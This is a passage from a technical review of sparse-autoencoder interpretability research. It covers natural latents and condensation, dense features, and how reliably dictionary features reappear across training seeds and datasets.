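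Only the topic filed under all three tokens reaches the minimum for every question. The "dog" feature exceeds the minimum by 0.5 bits for a question about token 2, where redundancy fails, and by 0.69 bits for a question about tokens 1 and 2, where mediation fails. These amounts equal the errors given earlier. Filing the whole first word adds one bit for any question that leaves out token 1, because the clerk also has to fetch the choice between "cat" and "dog", which is irrelevant to the question.

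This match is expected, because results published in March 2026 show that any natural latent gives a condensation. To construct it, we file Λ under all the observables and each observable under itself. The amount of information retrieved to answer a question about A is then H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xᵢ | Λ) over A. Mediation makes that sum nearly equal to H(X_A | Λ), so the total is nearly H(X_A) + H(Λ | X_A), and redundancy makes the last term small. The total exceeds H(X_A) by at most the mediation error plus the redundancy error.

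The converse is weaker. Given a good condensation, one can collect all the latent variables whose scopes include more than one observable from any chosen group. This collection mediates between the observables in the group, but recovering it may require all of them except one. It is a full natural latent only if nearly all the information that any members of the group share is shared by the whole group. Text contains many smaller groups that share information of their own, so condensation looks like the more suitable theory for text.

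Condensation also has an agreement theorem. If two condensations of the same observables are both perfect, then at each scope, the latent variables at that scope and broader ones in one condensation determine the corresponding variables in the other, and vice versa. This gives more detail than the theorem about natural latents, which matches only one undivided variable. But condensation counts two variables with the same scope as one, so applying it to patches of a gear still can't separate the gear's speed from its temperature.

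A good condensation may not exist either. Demski notes that sometimes not even an approximately perfect one is possible, because a quantity called interaction information can be negative. A simple example is two fair coins and a light that comes on when they match. Any two of the three are independent, so no pair has shared information to store in a common latent variable. Yet any two determine the third, so all three together contain only 2 bits, while storing each in its own latent variable takes 3.

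In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat says the theory still needs more realistic examples. His worked example uses a bag of biased dice, where each observable is built from rolls of a few dice and the latent variables are the biases. He expects trouble with concepts at neighbouring scales, such as a tree and one of its branches. An observer who hasn't looked at the branch may not know the tree's shape very well, yet the theory is meant to recover the tree without using information that belongs to the branch.

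His random-walk example is relevant to comparing dictionaries. In it, a path moves one step up or down at random, and a person summarises the path by recording its height at a few cut points, then at more cut points between those. If two people choose different cut points, none of their variables will match, but a few of one person's variables will roughly determine each of the other's. If concepts in text are like this, searching for one-to-one matches between the features of two dictionaries would understate how much the dictionaries agree.

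### Scoring dictionaries by condensation

A blog post in April 2026 described what seems to have been the first attempt to compute a condensation score for features taken from a neural network. It began with a four-layer transformer trained on the animal and tool sequences. A linear probe recovered the topic from the model every time. It was harder to decide which tokens to assign the topic to, because a direction in activation space doesn't specify which tokens it applies to.

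The experimenter assigned each feature to the tokens it was correlated with, so the topic was assigned to all three. If the experimenter had instead deleted the topic from the activations and checked which of the model's predictions got worse, the topic would have been assigned only to tokens 2 and 3, with the extra penalties shown in the table. The topic is correlated with token 1 but can't affect the model's prediction of it, because the model makes that prediction before it has any information about the topic.

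For the main tests, the experimenter collected 50,000 short sequences per dataset and usually took the activation at the last token, when the model has read the whole sequence. Three methods then supplied a few hundred features each: a sparse autoencoder; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most; and random directions, as a control. The experimenter turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept by choosing a threshold, filed the most informative concepts under their scopes, and measured how many bits they saved compared with storing every token separately. The experimenter reported each method's result at its best threshold.

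One dataset with a known answer had eight tokens and seven yes-or-no flags arranged in a tree: one flag for all eight tokens, one for each half, and one for each neighbouring pair. Each flag was on 15% of the time. The experimenter added noise and packed the seven flags into six dimensions, so they overlapped as concepts do in superposition. The sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score. At its best threshold, its features were on 15% of the time, which matched the true rate even though the method had no access to it. PCA and random directions did much worse.

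The next dataset was eight-word openings from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, run through both a small transformer and GPT-2 small. The sparse autoencoder again scored best, followed by PCA and then random directions, though the gaps were smaller. The autoencoder's top feature was active for "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about all eight positions. PCA's top feature was active when the last word was a function word, which gives information about only that position.

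The experimenter also asked a language model to describe the top eight features from each method and tested how well the descriptions predicted when the features would be on. The autoencoder's features averaged 0.62 and PCA's 0.55, where chance was 0.50. The autoencoder's scores varied a lot, and the "once upon a time" feature alone reached 0.95, so this is only slight evidence that its features are generally easier to describe than PCA's.

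PCA clearly won on the third dataset. Each prompt had five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and the model was supposed to continue with the second word. GPT-2 small did so 75% of the time. The words came from a pool of 50, so the variable shared by the first and sixth tokens, the identity of the first word, carried about 5.6 bits.

Each method could use four yes-or-no concepts to capture this variable. The autoencoder's best four were features like "word 1 is gym" and "word 1 is pen", each of which is on for 2% of prompts. Together, four such features hold less than 0.6 bits, because usually all four are off. PCA's concepts were each on for about a fifth of the pool, so four of them could hold up to 2.9 bits. PCA's lead was smaller when the experimenter reduced the pool to 8 words.

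Limiting the autoencoder to four features is a somewhat unfair test, since fifty would identify the word exactly. The experimenter replied that condensation requires one concept filed under tokens 1 and 6, and the autoencoder split it into fifty pieces with the same scope. Both points seem right. The dictionary contains the shared variable, but no single feature comes close to matching it. The topic in the animals example was likewise a group of two features. Sparse autoencoders fit a shared variable well when it is a rare yes-or-no fact and badly when it is a choice among many options.

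In three further settings, none of the methods saved more than about 0.1 bits. Two of the settings, a template with slots filled independently and two-digit addition, which GPT-2 can't do, had no shared structure by design. The third was random 12-token stretches of web text. The result there means that few of the text's shared concepts attach to a fixed position such as "the fourth token of the window", not that it has none. Sentence openings work better because the same things tend to happen at the same positions. For ordinary text, the observables would probably have to be units such as phrases or clauses.

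The experiment is small, and its scores depend on about a dozen choices. One of these, reducing every feature to a yes or no, discards most of the feature's information. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same under every choice the experimenter varied, but the size of the gaps between them changed. The number of possible scopes doubles with each extra token, so the method won't extend directly to long texts.

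More importantly, the experiment didn't test the agreement theorem, which predicts that two dictionaries with good enough scores will contain roughly the same concepts at the same scopes. The experimenter proposed checking this with two autoencoders trained from different random starts, but didn't do it. A good score for one dictionary shows that it fits the shared structure better than the alternatives did, but several dictionaries would have to agree to show that the structure determines which concepts they contain.

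### Features that are active much of the time

In the animals and tools example, a feature for "animals" would be on for half of all inputs. People who train sparse autoencoders usually regard such frequent features as faults, and some have added penalties to remove them. Neither condition for a natural latent restricts how often a variable is on. If many of these frequent features represent something real, sparsity is the wrong test for them.

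Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens, are by-products of training. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They deleted from the activations the subspace spanned by one dictionary's dense features, then trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary had almost no dense features. When they instead deleted a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary features, the new dictionary did have dense features. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. The activations evidently contain signals that are nearly always present, and a dictionary has to use some features to reconstruct them.

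However, the dense features are not always good units for describing those signals. Most of them come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A feature's score can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to represent a single variable that can be positive or negative, and each feature covers only half of its range.

Sun and colleagues sorted many of the dense features by what they track:

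- Some follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The paragraph features ignored line breaks that the researchers added only for formatting.
- Some in the early layers separate nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning from function words.
- Some near the output promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter.
- Some adjust how confident the model is in its predictions, with little direct effect on which token it prefers.

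A network needs all of these features to predict text, but several are poor candidates for natural abstractions in Wentworth's sense. How confident the model should be about the next token is a fact about the model's situation, and learners with other tasks would not need to track it. A feature can be real, in that the network computes and uses it, without summarizing the outside world.

The most interesting group of features stays active over long stretches of text, and their meaning changes with the text. In one passage, one feature in a pair was active for facts about casinos and the other for a search for a buyer, while in another passage the same two were active for healthcare and a press conference. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards one feature in such a pair, the continuation tended to shift towards that feature's meaning in that passage. A language model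 then compared the continuations with examples of the features. For the pairs that worked best, it found the comparison unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53–80% when they came from elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues suggest that these features may act as registers, which hold whatever the current subject is, but they can't rule out a fixed meaning too abstract to describe. If the register account is right, then within one passage such a feature behaves much as a natural latent should, since a reader can tell from any stretch of a passage about casinos that it is about casinos. But the feature's meaning would change between passages, so no single variable in the world would correspond to it, and a test that pooled data from many passages would miss what it does.

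More than half of the dense features remain unexplained. Sun and colleagues think that some are noisy mixtures of sparser ones. They also warn that a dictionary may find the right subspace but divide it up wrongly. As with the gear's speed and temperature, signals that are nearly always on together can be rebuilt equally well from many different sets of directions, so sparsity gives no reason to choose one set over another.

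Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give an extreme example. In the middle layers of many language models, a few numbers in the activation vector are enormous at certain tokens. Early layers produce these values to make attention settle on those tokens, and the values depend little on the text's content. They are so large that a single direction can account for 70–99.9% of the variation in the activations. A dictionary must reconstruct that direction to get a low error, and it typically does so by combining features that partly align with it and whose other components cancel out. Each training run produces a different set of these features.

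A dictionary can have a high reconstruction score and still miss much of the variation outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside that direction unexplained. If the dominant direction accounts for a share w of the total variation and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variation is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained fraction of the total. For this model, the factor is about 890.

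The two papers are consistent. Sun and colleagues worked mainly on Gemma 2 2B, one of the models where the dominant direction accounts for the least variation, at 78%. In that model, they found one pair of opposite features covering most of that direction, and Delisle and Tan found two closely aligned features that recur in every run. In both papers, the dense signal comes from the activations themselves. Whether a dictionary represents it with sensible features depends on the model and the training objective.

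### Testing the conditions directly

Some newer training methods bring back the relation between tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla et al., 2025) divides the dictionary into high-level and low-level features and adds a loss term that pushes the high-level ones to take similar values on adjacent tokens. This is close to requiring redundancy. A feature that never changes would satisfy that term trivially, so the loss also pushes the high-level features of different texts apart. The high-level features mostly tracked meaning and context, while the low-level ones tracked syntax.

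The new term does not address mediation, and it encourages redundancy between activations, which is easier to satisfy than redundancy between parts of the text because attention can copy information from one position to the next. If a network copies "token 1 is dog" into its activation at token 2, the feature can be recovered from either activation, although not from the second word itself. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) adds that temporal autoencoders still have to reconstruct the activation at each token, and argues that this favours surface features.

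Another option is to change the observables. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains SAEs on the average activation over a whole span of text, because concept features in ordinary dictionaries often fire on only scattered tokens in a relevant passage. Such a feature would fail a redundancy test between neighbouring tokens but might still pass one between paragraphs.

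As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of both mediation and redundancy for the dictionary features of a real language model. Researchers who work on natural latents expect the typical application to involve taking a candidate signal, found by any method, and checking whether it meets the conditions over some choice of observables. Two observables are enough, as a reply under Wentworth and Lorell's paper confirms, so a researcher could use the two halves of a document. To test redundancy, they would measure how well each half predicts the feature on its own. They would then test mediation by measuring how much one half still helps to predict the other once the feature is known.

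Results for rare features would be easy to misread. If a feature is on in one document out of 250, its on-or-off value has less than 0.04 bits of entropy. Its redundancy error is therefore smaller than in the coin example even if neither half of a document carries any information about it. The error is meaningful only as a fraction of the feature's entropy. Low entropy makes the redundancy error small, but it makes mediation harder to satisfy. A variable with 0.04 bits of entropy can account for at most 0.04 bits of what two halves of a document share, and they share their language, subject, author, style and much else. A feature for Korean text might be almost perfectly redundant, since nearly any sentence shows whether the text is Korean, but it would leave most of the shared information unexplained.

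We should therefore expect a single sparse feature to fail mediation on ordinary text. At best it could be one component of a natural latent, so the fair test of mediation uses a moderately small group of features. The group has to be small because a large enough one could pass by copying half of the document.

The theory's developers are not aiming for such a test; their priority is a general theory of agents. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, someone replying for the project said that anyone applying the results directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused about natural abstractions and also language". That warning is reasonable if the aim is to find human values inside a language model with today's theorems, but it is less persuasive against measuring two well-defined errors, particularly on data where the right answer is known. *From Isolation to Entanglement*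 (2025) generates suitable data with an artificial grammar. Each sentence has a labelled voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and the researchers can control how strongly these are correlated. They used the data to test whether dictionary features and probes separate the four concepts. Researchers could also group the sentences into short documents, with some labels shared within each document, and test whether a dictionary finds what the sentences have in common.

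## How many features reappear when a dictionary is trained again?

Mediation and redundancy are hard to measure in a real network. An easier way to check whether dictionary features are arbitrary is to train the dictionary again and see whether the same features come back. An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. A researcher can change the seed and keep the network, the activations and every other setting the same. If the activations have one best set of features and training reliably finds it, both dictionaries should contain the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues define a feature's stability as the probability that it reappears in an independently trained dictionary.

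### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Features have no natural order. Feature 12 in one dictionary may be feature 9,041 in the next, so researchers have to pair the features up before they can count how many agree. They usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. High values rarely occur by chance when there are many dimensions. Activations in Pythia-160M, a small language model that many of these studies use, have 768 dimensions. Among 32,768 random directions in that space, the closest one to any given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it.

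The simplest way to pair features is to match each feature in the first dictionary with its nearest neighbour in the second. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this method to the first public report on sparse autoencoders for interpretability, in 2022. The method's weakness is that several features can have the same neighbour. If one dictionary has three near-copies of a feature for Korean text and the other has one, all three count as having reappeared. With one-to-one matching, only one of the three can be paired with it. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

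The researcher also has to decide how similar two features must be to count as the same. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a strict rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when each feature is active. A feature counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Replacing the Hungarian algorithm with nearest-neighbour matching hardly changed their results.

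In other dictionaries, the share of features that counts as reproducible depends heavily on the rule used. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained dictionaries on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of features had a neighbour with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% were shared by Paulo and Belrose's rule.

Even a decoder cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard for calling two features the same. If two features with that cosine are always active on the same inputs with the same score, the difference between what they add to a reconstruction is still 77% as long as what either one adds, since √(2 − 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.77. The difference is larger if they are active on somewhat different inputs.

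*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features have the same effect on a network's output. Li trained five dictionaries in each of three settings, using two networks that process images. For each sampled feature, Li subtracted its contribution from the activations and recorded how the network's final output changed, then did the same with the feature's match in another dictionary. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Depending on the setting, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the test detects a real correspondence, but matched features do not always have the same effect.

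Cosines can also be misleadingly high. If the activations are centred far from zero, directions that point towards their average look alike. Brzozowski and Chung sorted Pythia-160M's activations into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.36 between the cluster centres, which fell to about zero once they subtracted the overall average activation. A dictionary whose features start at such centres and stay near them would look stable for this reason alone.

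### Many features appear in only one dictionary

For their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used 8 billion tokens of the model's own training text, always in the same order, and changed only the dictionaries' starting weights. Two such dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

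The matched pairs in the Pythia dictionaries fell into two clusters. In one, each feature had a close counterpart with a similar meaning. In the other, the matching algorithm had paired features that were mostly unrelated, because it must give every feature a partner.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each dictionary, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Features therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. The share found in only one dictionary fell slowly as the number of dictionaries grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some features would never reappear, though nine dictionaries are few to extrapolate from.

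Some of the features without counterparts had clear meanings. A language model described one as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the description predicted with 86.5% accuracy when the feature would be active. Its partner in the other dictionary, with which it had a cosine of 0.10, was about characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that other dictionary might never have found the country-name feature. On average, though, features that reappeared in more dictionaries had better descriptions.

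Agreement also depended on how Paulo and Belrose trained the dictionaries:

- Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features.
- Allowing more features to be active at once also reduced agreement.
- Longer training increased it.
- Agreement was roughly constant across the middle layers of the network and lower in the early layers and the last one.

On GPT-2, autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty agreed more on their features than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features recurred on GPT-2, but they used L1 training and smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose suspect that TopK's abrupt cut-off, where a tiny change in a score can switch a feature off, makes it easier for training runs to settle on different solutions. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the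 features a network uses.

### An average similarity of 0.8

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reject this pessimism. They responded to a preprint of Paulo and Belrose's paper from January 2025, and argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a standard measure of a dictionary's quality. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For dictionaries A and B with n features each, it is

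PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

where the sum runs over matched pairs and the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. In other words, it is the average decoder cosine after Hungarian matching. There is no threshold and no condition on the encoder. The formula ignores the sign of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a perfect match. That is questionable for sparse autoencoders, where scores can't be negative and opposite directions are therefore different features.

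Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and of 65,536 features on that of Gemma 2 2B. For each type of autoencoder they tried several levels of sparsity and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC:

| Type of autoencoder | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
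| Standard, with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Features that were active more often matched more closely across training runs. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10, and pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.12 averaged 1.7.

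High agreement would be less interesting if the dictionaries agreed on the wrong features, so Song and colleagues also compared dictionaries with the true features in artificial data. The data had 16 true features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. TopK dictionaries of the right size scored 0.97 against the true features, and standard ones scored 0.63. Agreement between runs rose along with the match to the true features and ended at about the same level.

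With only eight dimensions, however, chance alone produces high scores. By a rough calculation, two unrelated random sets of 16 directions would score about 0.6, so the standard autoencoder may have recovered very little. The same problem affects a test with 800 true features in 20 dimensions and dictionaries of only 80. These dictionaries scored 0.74 against the true features and 0.62 against each other, but 80 random directions would score about 0.67 against the true features. The scores on language models don't have this problem, because chance levels there are much lower.

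A dictionary can also find the true features and still differ from those trained in other runs. When Song and colleagues gave the autoencoder 160 features for only 80 true ones, it scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against other runs. Part of the gap arises because the first comparison counts only the best 80 features, while the second counts all 160. The rest arises because several features can match one true feature well, and each run may learn a different selection of them.

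Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect TopK dictionaries to agree. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most k features, and that no two combinations of k features produce the same activation. If the data also cover enough combinations, any two dictionaries that rebuild the data perfectly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features. Real dictionaries are far from meeting these conditions. They don't rebuild activations perfectly, and the proof that TopK training leads to a suitable dictionary requires every combination to occur in the data. With 16,384 features and k set to 20, there are about 10⁶⁶ ways to choose which features are active, but Song and colleagues trained on 500 million activations.

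### A share and an average

A share of 42% and an average of 0.82 sound like opposite findings, but both could describe the same pair of dictionaries. The table shows two imaginary cases with ten matched pairs each:

| Cosines of the ten pairs | Average | Share at 0.7 or more | Share at 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.95, six at 0.65 | 0.77 | 40% | 100% |
| Seven at 0.95, three at 0.35 | 0.77 | 70% | 70% |

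In the first case, the dictionaries seem to agree well if we report the average, but most features fail to reappear if we use a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise the share of features that reappear from 40% to 100%. The second case has the same average, even though most features reappear almost exactly and the rest don't reappear at all. The share depends heavily on the threshold unless the pairs form separate clusters.

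The two studies report enough detail to roughly compare their results. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58 and the average was 0.82, so the share above 0.7 must be between about 53% and 83%. Paulo and Belrose report an average similarity of 0.72 for pairs on which their two matchings agreed and 0.33 for the others, so their overall average must be below 0.72. Song and colleagues' dictionaries therefore probably agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's, although Song and colleagues would have found a lower share if they had also required the encoders to match.

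Several other differences could explain this. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Song and colleagues also selected the settings with the highest agreement, so their numbers reflect achievable rather than typical agreement, and they studied the residual stream instead of the output of an MLP layer. However, they trained on a sixteenth as many tokens, which should have lowered agreement. Brzozowski and Chung point out that every run in both studies saw the data in the same order, so neither study shows how much agreement would fall if the order changed as well.

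The studies do conflict over the L1 penalty. Song and colleagues found standard autoencoders the least consistent of all. Brzozowski and Chung report that Paulo and Belrose suggested dead features as a partial explanation. A dead feature is almost never active, so training barely moves it from its random starting direction, and it will match nothing in another dictionary. If 40% of features were dead with an average cosine of 0.1, and the rest matched at 0.75, the overall average would be 0.49. Song and colleagues' standard dictionaries did have many more dead features than their TopK ones. Their paper also mistakenly cites the 30% figure, which came from TopK autoencoders, as a result for standard ones.

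Tests on artificial data with more realistic dimensions suggest that the number of features also matters. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 768-dimensional activations from known features, with about 60 active at a time, and trained dictionaries with exactly as many entries as there were features. With 3,072 features, TopK and standard L1 dictionaries both had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true features. With about 9,000, the standard dictionary still scored 0.78 while TopK fell to 0.23, and with about 12,000 they scored 0.37 and 0.18. A score of 0.18 is close to what random directions would give. So TopK's advantage in Song and colleagues' eight-dimensional test doesn't carry over to larger problems, and Paulo and Belrose's ranking seems more plausible for large dictionaries.

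### Does more training data help?

Longer training increased agreement in both studies, which raises the question of whether dictionaries disagree simply because they haven't seen enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated this in October 2026. They trained four types of autoencoder on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using random samples of 5, 25 or 50 million activations. They then compared each dictionary with a reference dictionary that had the same settings but was trained on 500 million. For two of the four types, they report the percentage of features shared with the reference by Paulo and Belrose's rule:

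| Model and type of autoencoder | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, standard L1 | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard L1 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M, standard L1 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

The share rose with more data in every case and had not levelled off at 50 million. Other measures of quality improved much less. For example, replacing Gemma's activations with their reconstructions preserved the model's ability to predict text almost equally well with 5 million and 500 million. Judged by reconstruction alone, the small dictionary would seem nearly as good as the large one, although they shared almost no features. The standard dictionaries agreed more than the BatchTopK ones throughout, as Paulo and Belrose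 would predict. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because many of the standard dictionaries had far more features active at once.

Ghosh and colleagues also counted how often the encoder and decoder matchings gave a feature the same partner, regardless of cosine similarity. For Gemma's BatchTopK dictionaries, the two matchings agreed on 67% of features at 5 million activations and 83% at 50 million. They interpret this as a sign that features have recognisable counterparts early in training and that their directions become more precise later.

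Shared starting weights could also explain some of the matches. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, such as feature 2782 matched with feature 2782. With at least 16,384 features, this would be extremely unlikely if the starts were independent, so the runs probably began from the same weights. In the 2782 pair, the average cosine is below 0.2, and one feature is about the word "average" while the other is about mathematical formatting. They may have matched only because both retained a trace of a common starting direction.

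If the dictionaries had the same starting weights, the table probably overstates how much independent dictionaries would agree. Paulo and Belrose found a similar problem in an earlier study that matched features across layers using a public collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2. The collection's developers told them that every dictionary in it had the same seed.

It is also unclear whether the gains in the table come from more varied data or from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations last only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the full 500 million, so it is hard to see how both statements can be true. They never compared two dictionaries each trained on 500 million activations, so their results don't show how much disagreement would remain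 with that much data.

They prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data will approach the one trained on all of it as the dataset grows. But the proof assumes that training gets arbitrarily close to the best solution, and that all the best solutions contain the same features. If several dictionaries are equally good, adding data will not ensure that separate runs learn the same one.

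### What disagreement says about the network

Every comparison so far has used two dictionaries trained on the same network's activations, so their disagreements can't come from two networks learning different concepts. Low seed stability is therefore not evidence against Wentworth's convergence claim. The dictionaries disagree either because training fails to find the set of features that the activations determine, or because the activations don't determine a single set.

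The first of these does happen in artificial data. Choi and colleagues used activations that came from a known dictionary, and they recovered it almost perfectly when they replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that works out the best scores for each activation separately. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the dictionary, but ordinary autoencoders had failed to do so. Across their tests, agreement between runs was closely correlated with recovery of the true features (r = 0.90). Low agreement is therefore a useful warning of poor recovery, but only where a true dictionary exists.

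Real activations may not come from any such dictionary. Several sets of directions may rebuild them equally well, as with the gear's speed and temperature, and different runs can find different sets without either being wrong. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds and describing a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the network's true features. That seems the right default while nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between runs comes from having several equally good dictionaries and how much from imperfect training. The gains from longer training suggest that imperfect training accounts for at least some of it.

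Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. If he is right and dictionaries find these abstractions, a feature should usually reappear almost exactly or not at all when a dictionary is trained again. The two clusters that Paulo and Belrose found fit this prediction fairly well, but the dictionaries that Ghosh and colleagues trained on less data fit it badly. In the BatchTopK dictionary for Qwen3-8B with 50 million activations, 73% of features passed a threshold of 0.3, 49% passed 0.5 and 18% passed 0.7, so many were neither close matches nor unrelated. Longer training may or may not separate these into clusters.

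The theory of natural latents predicts that two sets of variables determine each other, and none of these measures tests exactly that. In Eisenstat's random walk, the two sets determine each other without any one-to-one matches between their variables, and both the share of matched features and PW-MCC would count this as disagreement.

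## Why do some features fail to reappear, and can training fix it?

Agreement between training runs varies with the dictionaries and the measure, from about 30% of features shared at the low end to an average similarity of 0.8 at the high end. Some features could change between runs because training is imperfect, or because several dictionaries are equally good and different runs arrive at different ones.

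### When the activations determine the dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective leave only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the features. Song and colleagues' theoretical argument that TopK dictionaries should agree relies on an identifiability result, which assumes that no two combinations of k features produce the same activation. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a uniqueness theorem with the same assumption. The assumption holds when any 2k features are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them cancels to zero. If two different combinations produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k features equal to zero. Hillar and Sommer also showed that k + 1 examples of every set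 of k features are enough data if the weights are random.

Besides the problems of imperfect reconstruction and too little data, real activations may break the independence condition. The condition fails whenever three features lie in one plane, because some weighted sum of their directions always cancels. It is also hard to check because computing the relevant quantity is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out, so researchers usually use substitutes that they can compute.

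In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved a version with weaker conditions. It restricts only the combinations of features that occur in the data, and allows a small reconstruction error. Features that occur together must be close to perpendicular, and the combinations must be varied enough. Two autoencoders that meet these conditions will have nearly the same features and nearly the same scores. Nelson and colleagues also proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same dictionary can be equally accurate and still activate different features on the same input.

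They then brought the autoencoder closer to the theory by allowing negative scores, penalising overlap between features that are active together, and replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step one. On artificial data from a known dictionary of 4,096 features, the average cosine between matched features in different runs rose from 0.61 to 0.999. Ordinary TopK was at a disadvantage in this test because the data contained negative amounts of features, which it can't represent with a single direction.

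On Pythia-160M, the same changes cut the reconstruction error by about a tenth but slightly lowered agreement, from 0.81 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to imperfect optimisation. The result would also be expected if Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, don't come from a single dictionary. Allowing negative scores without the other two changes raised the average cosine on Pythia to 0.87. Of the 40 features active on a typical input, the number whose counterparts were also active in the other dictionary rose from roughly 23 to 31.

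If dictionaries were identifiable, we might learn about the world from them, as well as about the network. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that a network trained to classify its inputs represents the latent variables behind the data up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding can then recover the individual variables. Their argument assumes that the process that generated the data from those variables is invertible, and that the training task depends on all of them. Both are strong assumptions for ordinary text.

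### Two dictionaries for one plane

Suppose a network represents some information in a plane. Dictionary A has three features in that plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. Dictionary B has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. A feature's score can't be negative. Any point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions of A, so those two features are enough to rebuild it exactly, and the same is true of B.

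| Point in the plane | Features used by A | Features used by B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° with score 1 | 60° and 300°, each with score 1 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0° and 120°, each with score 1 | 60° with score 1 |

If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, A and B have the same reconstruction error, average number of active features and average L1 penalty, so the training objective favours neither. But the nearest directions in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a researcher using a threshold of 0.7 would conclude that the dictionaries have no features in common.

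Now suppose that most activations lie along A's three directions. A then usually needs one feature where B needs two, so a sparsity penalty will favour A. Features that share a plane can therefore still be identifiable if they often occur without one another.

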